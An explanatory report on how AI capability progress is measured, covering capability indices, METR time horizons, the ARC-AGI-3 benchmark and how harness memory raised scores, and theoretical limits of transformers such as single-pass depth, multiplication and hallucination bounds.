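More recent figures show no sign of a slowdown. OpenAI used its own version of the ECI and measured progress of 16.4 points a year since August 2025. The difference from Epoch AI's 14 could come from the version or the period. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that METR's separate investigation inside Anthropic found progress very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years.

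### The objection that no scale has equal units

All these comparisons of speed assume that a unit of progress is the same size everywhere on the scale, just as a rise of one degree Celsius is the same amount of warming at 10 degrees as at 30. Lewis argues that no measure of AI capability has this property, so "faster" and "slower" depend on which scale someone chooses.

The logistic formula sets the size of the ECI's units. On a test with a steepness of 1, a rise from 27% to 50% counts as about the same gain as a rise from 88% to 95%. The researchers behind the index also tried a straight line, cut off at 0 and 100%, instead of the logistic curve. Lewis reports that the two fitted the benchmark data about equally well, explaining 86.4% and 86.8% of the variation, so the data cannot show which one gives the correct spacing between models.

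Lewis considers this a minor problem for the overall shape of the ECI, which looks much the same under different formulas. The larger worry is that the tests changed at the same time as the models. From 2024, designers released many new tests of mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which suit reasoning models. Lewis calculates that the new tests are on average about 1.5 times as steep as the older ones. If the statistical model does not fully correct for this change, it will overstate the rate of progress.

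METR's original suite also joins two kinds of task. About a quarter are very short software actions, and most of the rest are longer jobs that require many actions in a row. If a model's success rate on each action rises from 90% to 95%, its success rate on a chain of 20 rises from about 12% to 36%. Growth in METR's time horizon sped up at about the point where models had finished the short tasks, so the time horizon and the ECI may have shown the same false acceleration in 2024 rather than independent evidence of a real one. WeirdML V2, a single and less steep test, showed no acceleration.

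Lewis calls this evidence far from conclusive. Steeper tests could have arrived just as AI models actually began improving faster, and the statistical model could have accounted for the steepness correctly. The WeirdML result fits Lewis's explanation and Epoch AI's equally well. METR's November update can't settle the question either, because METR changed the tasks again.

The apparent size of an advance depends even more on whether it is measured in minutes or doublings. METR estimated time horizons of 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 for Opus 4.6. If capability is proportional to minutes, that increase was larger than all previous AI progress. Measured the other way, it was 1.3 doublings. Lewis suspects that the time people need grows exponentially with a task's difficulty, in which case steady progress in ability would produce exponential growth in time horizons.

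In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed measuring models by their perplexity after pretraining. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next piece of text. A perplexity of 10 is equivalent to choosing among ten equally likely options, and lower is better. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi observes that perplexity differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart, and then improved hugely up to GPT-6.2. By this measure, OpenAI's progress nearly stopped in the same years that growth in the ECI and the time horizon sped up.

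The main reason is that perplexity covers only pretraining, while most of the gains in that period came from later training and longer reasoning. Toby Ord, who also commented on Lewis's draft, worried that the curve's shape is an artefact of the measurement. OpenAI acknowledged that it had little text to test on. Even a perfect measurement of perplexity would not show what a model can do, and Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which perplexity.

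### What holds on any scale

Changing the scale can stretch or shrink the gaps between models, but it cannot change their order. If one model scores higher than another on a sound test, it is probably better at what the test measures, whatever the scale. It is often clear that one gap is much larger than another, even when nobody can say exactly how many times larger.

A complete stop in progress would also be visible on any scale. If successive models earned the same score on a test with valid questions and room for higher scores, no change of units would turn those scores into progress. On such a test, a lasting plateau is therefore easier to establish than a slowdown from one positive growth rate to another.

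Forecasts of specific achievements do not need equal units either. Someone can predict that a system will complete a certain kind of 40-hour programming task by a certain date, then check whether it did. The scale still affects the forecast, since a straight line through the logarithm of the time horizon gives a different date from a straight line through the hours, but the result shows which line was more accurate. Epoch AI's comparison of curves keeps much of its value because it tested predictions of later scores.

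For broader questions, Lewis recommends concrete indicators. To judge whether AI is a major cybersecurity risk, we could track the number of incidents, the price of insurance and reported vulnerabilities. Lewis thinks economic figures are the least bad summary of AI as a whole, because a doubling of unemployment matters to people in a way that an ECI of 300 may not. Economic figures also depend on how companies use AI, not just on what it can do, so a slow economic effect doesn't necessarily mean that capability is slowing down.

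### Using the transcripts of solved tasks

Written solutions may still distinguish the best models when scores no longer do. The October 2026 experiment in *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* had an AI judge compare such solutions on benchmarks in science, mathematics, coding and cybersecurity. The researchers grouped models by the half-year of their release. For each period, they took the three strongest models from the previous half-year, set aside the questions that all three had answered correctly, and used the remaining, harder questions as the check.

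The judge compared new models with earlier ones using only their correct solutions to the easy questions, and the researchers converted these comparisons into capability estimates. Across 16 models from late 2025 and early 2026, the estimates had an average squared error of 0.26, compared with 1.37 for a baseline that did not use the transcripts.

The baseline was easy to beat because it assumed that every new model was exactly as capable as the average earlier one. Extending the previous trend would probably have been harder to beat, but the comparison did not include that method. Still, the judge was probably responding to the quality of the work in the transcripts, because simple features such as length did not predict nearly as well. The improvement was clearest in coding, where the error fell from 2.14 to 0.14. It was statistically significant in coding and cybersecurity but not in science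 or mathematics.

Much of the information was in the models' reasoning, and hiding that reasoning more than tripled the error in coding, cybersecurity and science. This is a practical problem because companies often keep their models' reasoning private. Even without the reasoning, the judge beat the baseline in coding on all six closed models the researchers tried, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

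The researchers tested the method on five half-years in mathematics and five in science, and it failed to beat the baseline in four of the ten cases. The worst failure came in early 2025, with the first reasoning models. In mathematics, the average squared error was 0.24 for three ordinary models and 6.20 for five reasoning models. The judge underestimated the reasoning models' ability by 2.1 to 3.0 units. On a test with a steepness of 1, a model predicted to score 27% would have scored 75% to 88%.

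The link between how a solution looked and how capable the model was had changed with the new way of training. Removing the reasoning text from those transcripts cut the judge's error by only about half, so the unfamiliar text was only part of the problem. High ability was not the cause, since in the main experiment the error did not grow as new models moved further ahead of the old ones.

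## Limitations that were fixed and what they show about the rest

A weakness is easier to fix once a test has exposed it, because developers can collect the failures, look for a common cause and check whether each change raises the score. Some people therefore see a visible weakness in AI systems as an opportunity to improve them.

The argument works best if the model already has most of the abilities a task requires. Suppose a task has three parts, and a model gets them right with independent probabilities of 90%, 90% and 5%, so it completes the whole task about 4% of the time. If a developer raises the 5% to 90%, the success rate rises to 73%. But if two of the parts had started at 5%, raising one of them to 90% would increase the success rate only from 0.2% to 4%. A low score does not show how many weak parts there are, so it does not show how much fixing one would help.

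In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), Tom Davidson and three co-authors surveyed ways to get more out of a finished model, including better prompts, access to tools, harnesses and methods for picking the best of several answers. They converted each gain into the increase in training computation that would have had the same effect on the benchmark. Most methods were equivalent to more than a fivefold increase, and some to more than a twentyfold one. Any extra training they needed typically cost less than 1% as much as training the original model. Each figure applies to the benchmark on which researchers had tried the method, so multiplying the figures together would overstate the total gain.

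Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, called the removal of such obstacles "unhobbling" in the essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024). He compared early chatbots to a person who must answer a hard math question with the first thing that comes to mind. Letting the model write out its steps removed that handicap. He treated unhobbling as a separate source of progress, alongside more computing power and better algorithms, and expected it to turn chatbots into agents that could work like remote employees.

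A model's benchmark score can rise because a better harness lets it use abilities it already has, or because further training gives it new ones. You can't tell from the score alone which happened, as the dispute over ARC-AGI-3 shows.

### The rules and scoring of ARC-AGI-3

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the technical paper for the benchmark the ARC Prize Foundation released that March, describes 135 small video games. Each shows the player a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or select a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win, so the player has to find out by experimenting.

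The games are turn-based, so quick reactions don't help. They contain no words, numbers or cultural conventions such as green for "go", and the designers tried to avoid similarities with existing games. Later levels combine rules that the player should have learned in earlier ones. ARC Prize tests commercial models on 55 private games and keeps another 55 for its competition. The remaining 25 are public and easier.

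The score measures how efficiently a model learns and plays. For each level the model completes, the formula is

level score = (human actions / AI actions)²

The human figure is roughly the median number of actions among the testers who completed that level. If it is 10, a model scores 100% if it takes 10 actions, 25% if it takes 20, and 4% if it takes 50. ARC Prize stops the model at about five times the human figure and caps the extra credit for beating it.

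Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth 1/15 of the points and the last is worth 5/15. A model that completed only the first level of every such game, at human pace, would score 6.7%. A score of 0.5% on the 55 private games is equivalent to completing only about four first levels at that pace.

Squaring the ratio of human to model actions turns a moderate improvement in play into a large jump in score. A model that completed every level with about 3.6 times the human number of actions would score 7.8%, and one that needed about 1.8 times as many would score 30%. Halving the number of actions quadruples the score. Real models failed many levels outright, so their scores did not rise for this reason alone.

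ARC Prize describes the games as 100% solvable by humans, meaning that at least two of the ten people who tried each game completed every level. The newsletter writer Alberto, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, put human scores above 90%. But OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the game logs that the average tester scored 48% on the public games. As with ARC-AGI-2, the official human figure is far above an ordinary person's score.

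### From below 1% to 100%

When the benchmark came out, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score, 0.50%. Models from Google, OpenAI and xAI scored between 0.10% and 0.40%.

ARC Prize then studied 160 runs by two newer models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which had scored 0.43% and 0.18%. Its staff wrote out a winning strategy for each public game, had coding agents compare the models' reasoning with it, and checked the findings by hand. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* names three recurring errors:

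- The models noticed what an action did but did not work out the rule of the game. In one game, Opus 4.7 had discovered by its sixth move that one key turned a container and another dipped it in paint. It never realised that it had to point the container the right way before dipping it, to copy a target picture.
- They mistook new games for familiar ones. GPT-5.5 treated a game about key combinations as the arcade game Breakout.
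- They completed a level without understanding why. Opus 4.7 won the first level of another game in 37 actions, believing that a click teleported its character. The game was really about matching shapes and pushing them. The model kept its false theory on the second level and never recovered.

The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* predicted that the analysis would strengthen the case of critics who see language models as pattern matchers without real understanding. In their view, the errors came from how language models work, so better versions of the same technology would keep making them.

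The scores soon rose. ARC Prize's *Results* lists 7.8% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 9 July and 30.2% for Claude Opus 5 on 24 July. Opus 5 also completed five public games that no model had beaten, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026).

OpenAI's staff were puzzled by the 7.8%, because GPT-5.6 Sol had solved long-standing problems in mathematics and finished the video game Pokémon FireRed. Following ARC Prize's analysis of GPT-5.5, they looked at the model's attempts and found two problems with the harness. It discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model could see its past moves and some short notes, but not the plans behind them, and had to work out the game again each time. The harness also deleted the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters.

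OpenAI changed both settings. It kept the model's reasoning from one move to the next and had the system summarise old material, which the company calls compaction, instead of deleting it. On the public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text. With the new settings, GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels of a game in which no frontier model had got past the first level with the official harness.

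This is close to what the argument from visible weaknesses predicts. ARC Prize published a diagnosis, OpenAI used it to look for a cause, and a simple change nearly tripled the score without retraining. The result also casts some doubt on the diagnosis. ARC Prize found that GPT-5.5 kept reconsidering what kind of game it was playing, even after it had named the right rule. A model that loses its reasoning after every move could easily do that. Opus 4.7 had the opposite fault of holding on to wrong theories, which is harder to explain this way.

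In early September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra nearly reached the maximum score on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results on the private games for two harnesses. The standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it saves. The other, which ARC Prize calls a provider adapter, preserves the model's reasoning between moves and condenses long records.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Harness that keeps reasoning |
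|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

With the standard harness, the model did much better when it reasoned more before each move, perhaps because it could rebuild some of what it had lost. More reasoning made no clear difference once the harness kept the model's earlier reasoning. Higher effort also made the standard runs cheaper, because the model finished games in fewer moves. They cost about $26,000 at the maximum setting and $48,000 at medium.

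Astra needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. The score counts moves in the game but not the model's thinking time or cost. The 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 per game. Most people who solve these games finish them in a few minutes.

ARC Prize observed that Astra wrote down the rules of unfamiliar games as short logical statements and used its own shorthand to track what was happening. A few months earlier, the analysis of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 had found that they lacked this ability. The errors those two models made were not a permanent feature of language models.

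ARC Prize announced the results of its 2026 competition on 4 December. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with the adapter and 70.3% with the standard harness. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the best standard score, 81.2%. ARC Prize lists 97.7% for Fable 5.2 without naming the harness. This is presumably the adapter score, since the figures ARC Prize lists for GPT-6.2 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon match their adapter scores.

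Outside teams also did well with open models. Yi-Chia Chen of the Fields Model initiative scored 91.25% on ARC-AGI-2, the older test with static puzzles. The best competition score the year before was 24.03% (*ARC Prize 2025*, 2026). Chen's system worked without internet access, according to the winners' press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize*. Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.56%.

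Many recent models still do badly on ARC-AGI-3, even though the strongest ones have solved it. In the autumn of 2026, Grok 4.7 scored about 10%, and Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model, scored 2.8% although it had reached 61% on ARC-AGI-2. ARC Prize doesn't specify the harness for these runs, so a different one might have helped.

### Model, harness or practice

The harness clearly made a large difference, and the models improved as well.

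| Model | Standard harness | Harness that keeps reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (public games) | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

Reading across a row of the table shows the effect of the harness, and reading down a column shows the effect of the model. GPT-6 Astra did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol with either harness, even though Sol's scores come from the easier public games. With memory added to the harness, Sol would still have missed most of the points. Nearly solving the benchmark took both a stronger model and a harness with memory.

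Because of the difference between public and private games, a comparison that circulated in July also doesn't show that GPT-5.6 Sol was ahead of Claude Opus 5. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares Sol's 38.3% with Opus 5's 30.2%, but Opus 5 earned its score on the private games. With the official harness, Sol scored 7.8% on those games and 13.3% on the public ones.

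A harness can also contain the solution. ARC Prize hired researchers to build harnesses based on three public games and then tried them on the others. With a harness from Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another game. *ARC-AGI-3* concludes that such harnesses do not carry over from games their builders have seen to new ones. The example only partly supports this, because neither game is among the three the paper lists as the basis for the harnesses. The harness seems to have suited some unfamiliar games and not others. The result also showed, in the month of the launch, that a model with an official score of 0.5% could, with the harness, play at least one of these games almost as efficiently as people.

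After OpenAI published its results, François Chollet, who designed ARC-AGI-3, explained what help he thought models should be allowed. He ruled out any harness built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format. He accepted general settings that a developer offers to all its customers and did not design for ARC-AGI-3. By this standard, it is fair to let a model keep its reasoning, and the human testers could also remember what they had been thinking. Companies offer different settings, which makes their models harder to compare, but Chollet accepted this so long as ARC Prize reports the settings and the cost.

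Other results also suggest that memory was an important bottleneck. Strands Agents, which makes harness software, reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% with the company's ordinary product, compared with the model's official score of 30.2%. The 99.95% is the vendor's own figure and does not appear in ARC Prize's record. Faisal reports that Alexis Fox and co-authors won the competition's best-paper prize for a method that gives a model the complete history of a game and lets it search that history with code.

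More elaborate harnesses did not always help. Tufa Labs also won the competition's midyear prize, with a small open model that played by writing and running Python code. According to ARC Prize, the team credited its gains to better base models and to showing the model an image of the board. Tools the team made by hand for the games lowered the score.

The third possible cause is practice. Developers could see the format of ARC-AGI-3 from March, before Anthropic finished Claude Opus 5. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* calls it plausible that the company trained the model on similar puzzles, although there is no evidence that it used the exact ones. Anthropic has not explained the gain.

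Scores on the earlier ARC tests may partly reflect training on similar puzzles. Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think was given the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles as grids of numbers, with no mention of colours or the benchmark's name, yet in its reasoning it used the benchmark's own colour code, in which 3 is green and 6 is magenta. *ARC-AGI-3* takes this as strong evidence that the training data contained a lot of ARC material. A developer can also have a model invent and solve millions of similar puzzles, check the answers with a program, and train on the reasoning that led to correct answers. The model would then be familiar with the type of puzzle in the private test, even if it had never seen those particular puzzles.

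Practice can greatly raise scores on a puzzle test like ARC-AGI-2. In the spring of 2025, the best reasoning systems scored below 5% on it. In 2026, a model with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard. A network that small has nothing like the general abilities of those reasoning systems, so a good score on this kind of puzzle does not require such abilities.

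Opus 5 scored 30% on ARC-AGI-3, compared with 1.5% for its predecessor, Opus 4.8, and around 20% for Anthropic's Fable models. To test how broad this gain was, the researcher Guanghan Ning ran Opus 5 on Witness, a private benchmark of interactive puzzle games. It scored 43.4, about the same as Kimi K3 and Claude Fable 5, and improved on Opus 4.8 by far less than it had on ARC-AGI-3.

Individual games on Witness fitted the same pattern. Opus 5 wrote out the hidden rules of a puzzle with common mechanics before making its first move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 on a puzzle that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thought these results were to be expected if Anthropic had trained the model on puzzles of this genre, though results on Witness can't show what was in the training data.

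Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize replied that a puzzle with familiar mechanics may not test novelty, and that the poor result on one unusual game could be an isolated setback. Opus 4.8 had also beaten Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games, although its total score was much lower. Ning later clarified that Opus 5 had also made broader gains on Witness, but that they were much smaller. ARC-AGI-3's scoring may explain part of the difference, because squaring the efficiency exaggerates improvements in play. Practice on the format is still a likely cause of some of the increase.

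Ning did not think this was a reason to dismiss the progress. Models first mastered simple programming tests such as HumanEval, then contests with new problems, and developers now sell capable coding agents. If researchers keep adding unusual cases, the skills models learn from puzzle games might broaden in a similar way.

Secret tests can help separate practice from general ability. Epoch AI's *Mystery Game Puzzles* consists of 100 positions from a variant of a well-known game, which Epoch AI does not name, so developers cannot easily prepare for it. In *My Text-Based Adventure Benchmark Cracked by Claude Opus 5*, James describes another such test, a homemade dungeon game that no model had completed before Opus 5. Anthropic is unlikely to have trained a model for one person's game, but James had adjusted the harness the night before, which may have contributed to the result.

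### Earlier reversals

Something similar had happened on a smaller scale with ARC-AGI-2. In December 2025, the start-up Poetiq scored 75% on its public puzzles with GPT-5.2, about 15 percentage points above the previous best, according to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025). Poetiq did this by changing the prompts and the code around the model, for less than $8 per task.

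Some weaknesses have disappeared without anyone repairing them. In 2022, the Inverse Scaling Prize offered money for tasks on which larger language models did worse than smaller ones. Such tasks seemed to show a fault that more computing power would make worse. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie et al., 2023) describes the eleven winners. One of them, hindsight neglect, asks whether taking a given bet was the right decision. In the worked examples, every good bet wins and every bad one loses, but the final question is about a good bet that lost or a bad one that won. Larger models were more likely to judge the decision by its outcome.

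Wei and colleagues then tested still larger Google models on the eleven tasks in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022). On six of the tasks, scores fell as models grew but rose again at the largest size. The likely reason is that each task contains an easier, misleading task, such as checking who won the bet. Small models can do neither task, medium-sized models learn the misleading one, and very large models learn to ignore it. In 2023, OpenAI reported that GPT-4 answered all the hindsight neglect questions correctly.

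But scores on four of the eleven tasks were still falling at the largest model size that Wei and colleagues tested. McKenzie and colleagues also point to tasks on which scores first rose with model size and then fell. Both upward and downward trends can therefore reverse in larger models.

### Whether the next limit will fall too

People often infer from such cases that developers will probably overcome the present weaknesses, because they overcame many earlier ones that looked like limits of the method. In July 2026, when the best score on ARC-AGI-3 was 7.8%, Alberto wrote that models would saturate the test by the end of the year if the trend on the chart continued, and they did so within two months.

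One objection is that developers may have fixed the easier problems first. For example, a system might have 20 weaknesses, 10 easy and 10 hard, and in each period developers might have a 90% chance of fixing each easy one and a 10% chance of fixing each hard one. In the first period, they would fix an average of nine easy weaknesses and one hard one, a success rate of 50%. The ten that remain would then include, on average, nine hard ones, so the expected success rate in the next period would be only 18%. Projecting the past rate forward would be much too optimistic.

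This does not seem to have happened with the ARC benchmarks, which lasted for shorter and shorter times even though ARC Prize designed each new version around things that existing systems could not do. The first lasted about five years after 2019. Models passed 85% on the second within about a year of its release in March 2025, and GPT-6 Astra nearly completed the third in less than six months. The calculation with the 20 weaknesses assumes that the chance of fixing a hard problem stays the same, but stronger models and new training methods can raise it.

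Effort has grown too, which makes the comparison less impressive. The first ARC competition had 913 teams in 2020, while the 2026 contests for ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3 had 3,543 and 4,923. Companies also had more reason to work on benchmarks once they became famous.

A more serious difficulty is that the solved tests resemble each other. All three ARC benchmarks use coloured grids, and a program can check whether the solver has succeeded. *ARC-AGI-3* gives two conditions under which today's reasoning models can automate a field. The underlying language model must know enough about the field, and the field must provide exact feedback on whether an answer is correct. Most of the limitations that were fixed quickly were in fields that met both conditions, or where developers could meet them by generating more examples.

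Past fixes are good evidence that developers can fix a weakness when they can easily measure it and give models a lot of practice on it. They are weaker evidence about work that needs expert judgement, such as designing a useful AI evaluation, or about lasting learning. The harness that solved ARC-AGI-3 lets a model remember its reasoning during a game, but playing does not change the model itself.

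The record also leaves out limits that developers avoided without fixing. Developers solved the first ARC benchmark by adding extended reasoning, but in March 2026 the newest language models still did poorly on it without that reasoning. Whether this counts as overcoming a limit depends on whether the limit was supposed to apply to a particular method or to AI systems in general.

Counting past successes is also a crude way to judge a new weakness, because there is sometimes direct evidence of how hard that weakness will be to fix. If a model succeeds with one harness and fails with another, as Opus 4.6 did on a game in March, it already has at least part of the ability. A small change that raises scores on many tasks at once is also encouraging.

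### The first-step fallacy

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made a different objection in *A History of First Step Fallacies* (2012). The fallacy is to assume that an early success is a step towards the final goal, so that more steps of the same kind will reach it. Climbing a hill, for example, brings a person closer to the sky, but nobody can get there by climbing more hills. Dreyfus took the idea from the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who had criticised the optimism of AI researchers in the 1960s.

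In 2020, a program search scored 20% on the first ARC benchmark, and most entrants used the same style of program for the next three years. The large gains came later from training on each new puzzle and from models with extended reasoning, so the 20% score was not a first step towards solving the benchmark with program search.

But those large gains did come, and this is the main reply to Dreyfus. The fallacy undermines a forecast that one particular method will reach the goal much more than a forecast that some method will, because researchers can abandon one method and try another. AI as a whole has changed methods in this way. The programs Dreyfus criticised in the 1960s followed rules that people had written, and they never developed into general intelligence. Language models, which learn from data, can now do many things those programs could not. A history of failed methods is not enough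 to rule out every method. That would take something stronger, such as a proof of impossibility.

Repeated progress on a test is a fairly good guide if the goal is a high score on that test, but the objection has more force if the goal is general intelligence. ARC Prize defines artificial general intelligence as the ability to acquire any skill that a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and the benchmark's 135 puzzle games cover a small part of that. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, Chollet argued when the benchmark came out that a true AGI would eventually solve it, since ordinary people can. That does not mean that any system that solves it is an AGI.

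The high ARC-AGI-3 scores alone are modest evidence that AI systems have a general ability to handle new situations, because practice on this type of game could probably have produced much of the result. Large gains on a private test with unfamiliar mechanics would be stronger evidence, because narrow practice would be much less likely to produce them.

ARC Prize accepts that its next test has to measure something different. It plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027, with tasks that require a system to create new ideas instead of applying known ones. Given the ARC-AGI-3 results, it would make sense to check whether the harness lets models keep their reasoning before treating low first scores as a limit.

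## What proofs of impossibility show about AI limitations

If someone proved that no AI system could do a certain task, past success in fixing other weaknesses would be no reason to expect that task to be solved. Researchers have published several impossibility proofs about language models, and some are often cited as evidence of lasting limits. But each proof applies only to the kind of system it describes, under its own assumptions, and that system may differ a lot from the ones people use.

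### The limit on a single pass

Most large language models are transformers, networks that process text in a fixed number of layers. At each token, a layer combines information from the earlier tokens and passes the result to the next layer. One run through all the layers, called a forward pass, produces one new token. A longer text gives each layer more to compute in parallel but does not add layers.

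Suppose a prompt lists 1,000 successive rearrangements of five cups and asks for the final order. A quick method combines neighbouring rearrangements in pairs, leaving 500, then 250, and so on. If each layer does one round of pairing, a model needs about 10 layers for 1,000 rearrangements and 20 for a million. Unless there is a better method, a model with a fixed number of layers therefore fails once the list is long enough.

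There is probably no better method. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) explains that everything a transformer can compute in one pass lies in the problem class TC⁰. Problems in this class can be solved by circuits of fixed depth whose size grows only polynomially with the input (for example, as *n*² or *n*³ for an input of length *n*). The cup problem is widely conjectured to lie outside TC⁰.

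A model can get round the limit by writing down the order of the cups after each rearrangement. Each pass then has to apply only one rearrangement to an order that is already in the text. Merrill and Sabharwal worked out how much such steps add. Let CoT(*t*) be the problems that some transformer can solve with *t* intermediate steps, and TIME(*t*) the problems that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can solve in about *t* steps. Leaving out logarithmic factors, they proved that

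TIME(*t*) ⊆ CoT(*t*) ⊆ TIME(*t*² + *n*²)

With *t* intermediate steps on an input of length *n*, a transformer can do anything the machine can do in *t* steps, but nothing that takes the machine much more than *t*² + *n*² steps. If the number of intermediate steps grows only with the logarithm of the input length, they add little power at best. If the number grows in proportion to the input length, the transformer can solve the cup problem. With a polynomial number of steps, transformers can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

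The left half of the formula assumes an idealised form of attention, the mechanism that combines information across tokens, and a small change to the standard design. It shows that a suitable transformer exists, but not that training would produce it. Merrill and Sabharwal also expected that a polynomial number of passes through a large model would often take too much computation to be practical.

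The limit affects trained models. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan et al., 2026) proves that if a model's chain of thought is erased or replaced with filler, the model can do no better than the best fixed-depth circuit, however it was trained. In one experiment, small transformers tracked five objects through a sequence of rearrangements, with 60 possible results. They solved every length tested, up to 128 rearrangements, but did no better than chance when the researchers erased their written steps.

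Larger open models lost 52 to 82 percentage points on two sets of mathematics problems, MATH-500 and AIME, when the researchers erased the models' chain of thought. Shuffling its sentences did not lower their scores. The drop shows that the models rely on their written steps, but it doesn't show that the problems require those steps, because nobody knows how well a fixed-depth circuit could do on these problems.

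### Multi-digit multiplication

Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) used multiplication in *Faith and Fate* to argue that transformers might have a built-in limit. GPT-4 correctly multiplied two three-digit numbers 59% of the time, and its accuracy fell to almost zero as the numbers got longer. The researchers then trained GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication problems. It became nearly perfect on problems of the sizes in its training data but failed on larger ones, even when the training examples showed every step. Two much longer training runs, which cost $50,000 and $40,000, did not help.

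Dziri and colleagues concluded that the models matched patterns from their training instead of learning a general method. They also argued from theory that errors build up over many steps, and suspected that having the models write out their steps could not solve the problem.

The limit on a single pass does not explain these failures. Long multiplication of two *n*-digit numbers takes *n*² single-digit products, or 9 for three-digit numbers and 225 for 15-digit numbers. A model that writes out its work can do that many steps.

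A model may not even need to write out the intermediate steps. Feng, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *How Numerical Precision Affects Arithmetical Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs*, proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can multiply without them if it stores its internal numbers at standard precision, such as 32 bits. The width it needs grows only with *n*². At a fixed low precision, such as 4 bits, the width must grow faster than any polynomial in *n*. Developers can avoid this impossibility result by using more bits.

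Training seems to have been the main obstacle. Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, trained small transformers to multiply four-digit numbers and give only the answer. With ordinary training, accuracy stayed below 1%, even in a larger model with 12 layers. A model with two layers reached 100% when the researchers trained it with written steps and gradually removed them. The model with ordinary training had learned the digits at the ends of the answer but not those in the middle, which depend on many pairs of digits. Training the model to predict a running sum along with the answer also fixed the problem.

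Written steps could also make up for a model's small size. *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT* (2024) compared GPT-4 with GPT-2 Small, which has 117 million parameters. GPT-4, prompted to show its work, scored 77% on the smallest of four problem sizes and 0% on the largest. GPT-2 Small scored 100% on all four after training on worked solutions.

General-purpose models also improved. Yuntian Deng, a computer scientist, told the University of Waterloo that GPT-4o struggled with four-digit numbers, while OpenAI's reasoning model o1 struggled mainly beyond nine digits. In June 2026, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 answered all 35 questions correctly in *LLM Mental Math*, an informal test that goes up to nine digits. No model had solved the hardest problem a year earlier, but the test's author later found that the software had rounded the expected answer, so the earlier test may have marked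 correct answers wrong.

Accuracy still falls on longer numbers. The frontier models in *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) stayed above 50% up to eight digits, and all the models failed at 15 digits. A system that can run code avoids this problem, because a one-line program multiplies 15-digit numbers exactly.

### False statements and rare facts

Language models sometimes hallucinate, meaning that they confidently state falsehoods. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) gave a mathematical reason to expect this even under ideal conditions. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) extended the argument and explained where it stops applying.

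They started from a simpler task, which is to tell valid statements from false ones in an equal mixture of both. Any language model can do this task after a fashion if we count a statement as valid whenever the model gives it a probability above a fixed threshold. A model that often misclassifies statements must also produce false ones:

error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |*V*| / |*E*| − *δ*

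Here |*V*| and |*E*| are the numbers of valid and false statements. For a birthday the ratio is tiny, because one date is right and 364 are wrong. The last term, *δ*, measures how badly calibrated the model is. It compares the total probability the model gives to statements above the threshold with how often those statements occur in the training text.

The theorem has its clearest consequence for facts that follow no pattern. Nobody can work out a stranger's birthday from other birthdays, so a model has to have seen it. Kalai and colleagues estimated how many such facts are missing from the training text by counting those that appear in it exactly once. If many facts appear only once, many others probably do not appear at all. They proved that, with at least 99% probability,

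error rate ≥ *s* − 2 / |*E*| − (35 + 6 ln *N*) / √*N* − *δ*

where *s* is the share of the *N* training examples whose fact appears only once. If *s* is 20% and there are 100 million examples about birthdays, the two middle terms come to about 2%. A well-calibrated model would then get at least 18% of birthdays wrong, even if every statement in its training text were true.

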